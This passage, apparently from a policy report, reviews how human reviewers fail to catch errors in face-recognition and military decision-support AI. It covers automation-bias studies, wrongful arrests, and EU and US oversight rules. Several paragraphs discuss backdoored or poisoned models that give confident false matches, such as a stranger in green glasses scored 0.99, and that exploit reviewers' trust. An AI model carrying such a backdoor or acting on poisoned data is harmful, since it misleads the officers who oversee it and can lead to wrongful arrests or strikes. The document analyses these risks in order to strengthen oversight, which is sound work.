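Matching strangers' faces is difficult even without a machine. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and in a separate comparison they did no better than students. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person makes mistakes on 10–30% of trials in standard tests with unfamiliar faces. A catch rate of 80% is therefore a reasonable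 assumption for a reviewer working alone and without hurry.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested how a verdict already on the screen affects people's judgement of whether two faces match. Participants judged 210 pairs of photographs, of which 195 showed the same person twice and 15 showed two similar-looking people. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved", with labels like those shown to passport-gate supervisors. The label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. Fysh and Bindemann told one group of 30 students to ignore the labels, and told another 30 that some labels were wrong and that they should check every pair carefully.

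The table gives their accuracy on the pairs that showed two different people. The last column corresponds to a false match.

| Instruction | Label "different" (right) | "Unresolved" | Label "same" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair carefully | 70% | 69% | 48% |

If officers reviewed the 20 false alerts as the second group did, about ten would remain, compared with about six if they saw no verdict. Students who tried to ignore the labels resisted the wrong ones somewhat better, but the groups were so small that the difference between the two instructions may be due to chance.

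A third group of students saw no wrong labels during the first two-thirds of the task, and at the start they also learned after each answer whether they had been right. When wrong labels then appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower than with correct labels. This figure is imprecise because each of the 30 students saw only one such pair with a wrong label. The direction of the result still matters for poisoning, because officers who supervise a backdoored model may have seen months or years of good answers and learned to trust it.

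These were students in a laboratory. Fysh and Bindemann note that a real supervisor may watch up to seven gates at once, which probably makes the task harder.

Later experiments found similar problems. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a simulated recognition system improved people's accuracy, most of all when they had the least time. But they tended to follow it when it was wrong, and they never became as accurate as the system alone, even though the researchers had told them its true accuracy. They overruled correct decisions and let errors stand. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes earlier work in which participants did the same. In its own experiment, people who trusted automation more gained more from the system's help. Trust that helps officers when the system is usually right may hurt them when somebody uses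 a backdoor.

Reviewers may not notice that an algorithm is influencing them. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that when faces were masked, reviewers were less accurate and depended more on the algorithm's decisions, but their confidence stayed the same. An agency therefore can't rely on its officers' own accounts to find out whether they judge independently.

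Showing officers a similarity score can help them catch ordinary errors, because the score warns them about borderline cases. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people who saw only the verdict "match" or "mismatch" soon leaned towards answering "match". The effect was smaller and slower to appear in people who saw the score, and the researchers recommend always showing it. However, a backdoor can produce a wrong answer with a very high score, such as the 0.99 for a stranger in green glasses in the earlier example. An officer who has learned to rely on scores would have less reason to doubt that answer.

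### Choosing from a list of candidates

Police investigators often start with a picture from a security camera and use face recognition software to find the most similar faces in a database. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people use such lists. For real Australian passport photographs, commercial software picked the most similar faces from a database of more than a million. Each participant saw a photograph with eight candidates and had up to 18 seconds to pick the same person or answer that none matched. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the right person.

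| Participants | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and other members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who regularly use such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Experienced passport officers did no better than new ones, but individual results ranged from 20% to 85%. The researchers suggest choosing reviewers by testing them, which would cost an agency little. The specialists' advantage came from rejecting wrong faces, the skill that matters most for stopping false matches. When the right person was on the list, they missed that person as often as everyone else did. Their average is uncertain because there were only seven specialists.

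A large database makes the reviewer's job harder. Among a million faces, the software can find several strangers who closely resemble the person in the picture, and it shows them all to the reviewer. In real passport checks, the right answer is also usually "none of them", since by one estimate only about one application in 400 is fraudulent. People miss rare targets more often, so White and colleagues expect performance at work to be worse than in their test.

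### Advice about enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and showed them pictures of aircraft that belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, participants identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

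Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation, but this understates how readily they followed it. There were only two possible answers and the recommendation was wrong about half the time, so it should have contradicted the participant's first answer in about half of those rounds. If participants switched only when the recommendation contradicted them, they switched in nearly half of those cases.

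People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI followed its advice most. After allowing for other differences between participants, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that this group changed their answers after the AI's advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. People who were better at the task followed the AI less often. Those who got every practice round right followed it 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every one wrong.

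These percentages aren't error rates, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. They also compare different people, so they don't prove that a short course on AI would make an officer more gullible. But they suggest that practice at identifying aircraft unaided protects people at least as well as general knowledge about AI. The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is acceptable for a simple task that junior personnel would do, but recommend repeating the study with people who work in national security.

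### Wrongful arrests

American police have repeatedly arrested the wrong person after a false face match. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* counts at least 15 people, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen. Nobody has linked any of these cases to poisoning, but an officer sees the same thing on the screen whether a false match comes from a poor photograph or from a backdoor.

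Robert Dillon's case shows how much untouched evidence can be available. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), face recognition software matched Dillon to the suspect with a reported 93% confidence. Dillon lived about 300 miles away and said he had never been to the town. Police arrested him the following August. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

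According to Dillon's lawsuit, an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and an investigator searched for a match with these grainy pictures. The investigator also checked the police's number-plate readers, which had not recorded Dillon's cars in the town within 48 hours of the crime. The suspect had collected food ordered in advance, but the police allegedly never asked McDonald's for the order or payment records. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, which was unlikely to describe Dillon, who was from the other end of the state. No court has yet tested these allegations.

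The software finds the closest face in its database, and if the real suspect isn't in the database, the closest face belongs to somebody innocent. A high similarity score, such as 93%, then means only that the innocent person looks like the suspect.

A witness picked Dillon out of a set of photographs. Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* explains the lawsuit's objection to treating this as independent confirmation of the software's match. The police build the line-up from the software's candidate and several other people who broadly fit the description. The software chose the candidate because he resembled the suspect, so he probably resembles the suspect more than the others do, and a witness is likely to pick him even if he is innocent.

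A calculation with invented rates shows how much evidence this destroys. Suppose that a witness picks a guilty candidate 60% of the time. In a fair line-up of six, she picks an innocent candidate one time in six, but if the candidate is the best lookalike, she picks him half the time:

$$\frac{0.60}{1/6} = 3.6 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.60}{0.50} = 1.2$$

These ratios measure how much the witness's choice should raise the odds of guilt. If the police began with a 20% probability that the candidate was guilty, a choice from the fair line-up raises it to 47%, but a choice from the line-up with the lookalike raises it only to 23%. Records of who paid for the food don't have this problem, because nobody selected them for resemblance to the suspect.

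The complaint also says the officer omitted evidence in Dillon's favour from his application for an arrest warrant. A judge who sees only the evidence the first reviewer chose can't provide an independent second review.

Two other lawsuits concern police who allegedly ignored written rules. Lipps lived in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles from the North Dakota banks where the thefts took place. Biometric Update reports that she accuses a detective of seeking a warrant without corroborating the match, although local and state policies forbade officers to rely on face recognition alone. In Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the police department's policy also treated matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

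The arrests don't show how often human review fails. When an officer spots a false match and rejects it, nobody sues and no newspaper reports it. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many false matches police received, including the ones they rejected.

### Objections and replies

Some decisions leave no time for careful review. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to the accidents, as did the crews' established practice of relying on the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues, who include army and navy air defence among their case studies, recommend better training, design and procedures to counter automation bias. When a crew has only seconds to act, people make the important decisions earlier, such as when the system may fire automatically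 and where it must not.

In other cases the shortage of time is a shortage of staff. The White House's count of targets struck in Iran comes to about 340 a day. If a careful review takes half an hour, 340 reviews take 170 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A large military can provide that many reviewers. At two minutes per target, the reviews take less than 12 hours in total, but nobody can check much independent evidence in two minutes.

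In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect. He thinks the policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers escape responsibility for it. An officer who approves every alert is an example, since her approval only changes who takes the blame.

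Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. This is compatible with human mediation as defined here, which already requires time, information and authority. An agency can gather some of this evidence by mixing known false matches with the real ones. If officers catch 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of about nine points. This estimate is imprecise, but good enough to distinguish an independent reviewer from one who catches 30%. White and colleagues similarly suggest that passport offices could insert known matches into candidate lists to measure how many the staff miss.

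Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems both rely on Wikipedia, scientific papers and other public sources, so poisoned sources can lead both to the same false conclusion. An analyst who doubts a chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo may search the web, find the planted page the chatbot got it from, and feel reassured. The value $e$ in the formula is then close to zero, however long she searches. She needs evidence with a different origin, such as a report from an inspector who opened the containers.

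Hershkovitz recommends exercises that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when an AI system's answers are plausible but unreliable. He also wants agencies to have procedures ready for working without data they no longer trust. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials caught the mistake only after several failures to check.

Decision support systems can influence a person before the review begins. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that a ranked list of targets narrows the choice before the commander sees it. Wood and colleagues list related objections from other researchers, including framing effects (the way a choice is presented changes the answer) and action bias (a preference for acting over waiting). A commander who sees three ways to strike a building may pick the best one without asking whether to strike it. If an analyst writes down her assessment before opening the list,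 the commander has at least one opinion that the list did not shape.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry that analysts who keep deferring to a system will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Regular practice without the system could prevent this, though it would slow their work somewhat.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, suggest questions for commanders to ask before they use such a system. Does everyone understand what it should and should not be used for? Do the training data support its conclusions, how were they collected, and how often are they updated? How does the operator interpret its outputs? Probasco and colleagues are especially wary of all-purpose assistants based on language models, because operators will probably use them for untested tasks. These questions can reveal that a system was trained on old data or data from the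 wrong country, but are less likely to reveal poisoning, which the supplier may not know about.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific requirement for human review of face recognition. Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on an identification by a remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule covers systems that search for a person among many, such as a watchlist camera, but not a gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their passport.

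Two reviewers can help a lot if they work independently. If each catches 80% of false matches and either can stop the action, both miss only 4%, which leaves on average fewer than one of the 20 false alerts. If each relies on the score and catches only 30%, both miss 49%, which leaves about ten. More could remain if the second reviewer sees that the first has already accepted the match.

The Act allows exceptions for some of the most important uses of surveillance cameras. The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Because the rule covers only actions based on an identification, it does not help when the system fails to identify a wanted person.

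Article 15(5) addresses poisoning directly by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or pretrained components. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, an article in a Catalan newspaper, connects this with Article 10, which requires suppliers to manage and document where their data come from.

Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

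US courts are beginning to set limits case by case. In November 2026, according to ID Tech, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that the detective did not, at this stage, have the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable, and other courts don't have to follow it. But it gives police officers a personal reason to look for corroboration, which the department's own policy apparently had not given them.

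The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, because this depends on the weapon and the situation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the start of the 2026 war with Iran, say that the directive does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected these systems on the mistaken assumption that a person who makes the final decision has also exercised judgement.

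| Rule | Human review it requires | Main gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people separately confirm an identification | Possible exceptions for police and borders | From December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | None; it requires protection against poisoning | Measures only "where appropriate" | From December 2027 for biometric identification |
| Kentucky ruling | Evidence beyond the AI match before an arrest | One trial court, at an early stage | November 2026 |
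| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" human judgement over weapons | Leaves out decision support systems | 2023 version |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. Under their proposal, a named person in the chain of command would answer for every engagement in which an AI system generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each target carefully at every stage, and the systems would undergo mandatory legal reviews. The systems would also keep logs, which would help an investigator discover which false record had put a building on the list. If a poisoned model left a threat off the list, operators would have no recommendation to review, and a commander would need other sources to identify the threat.
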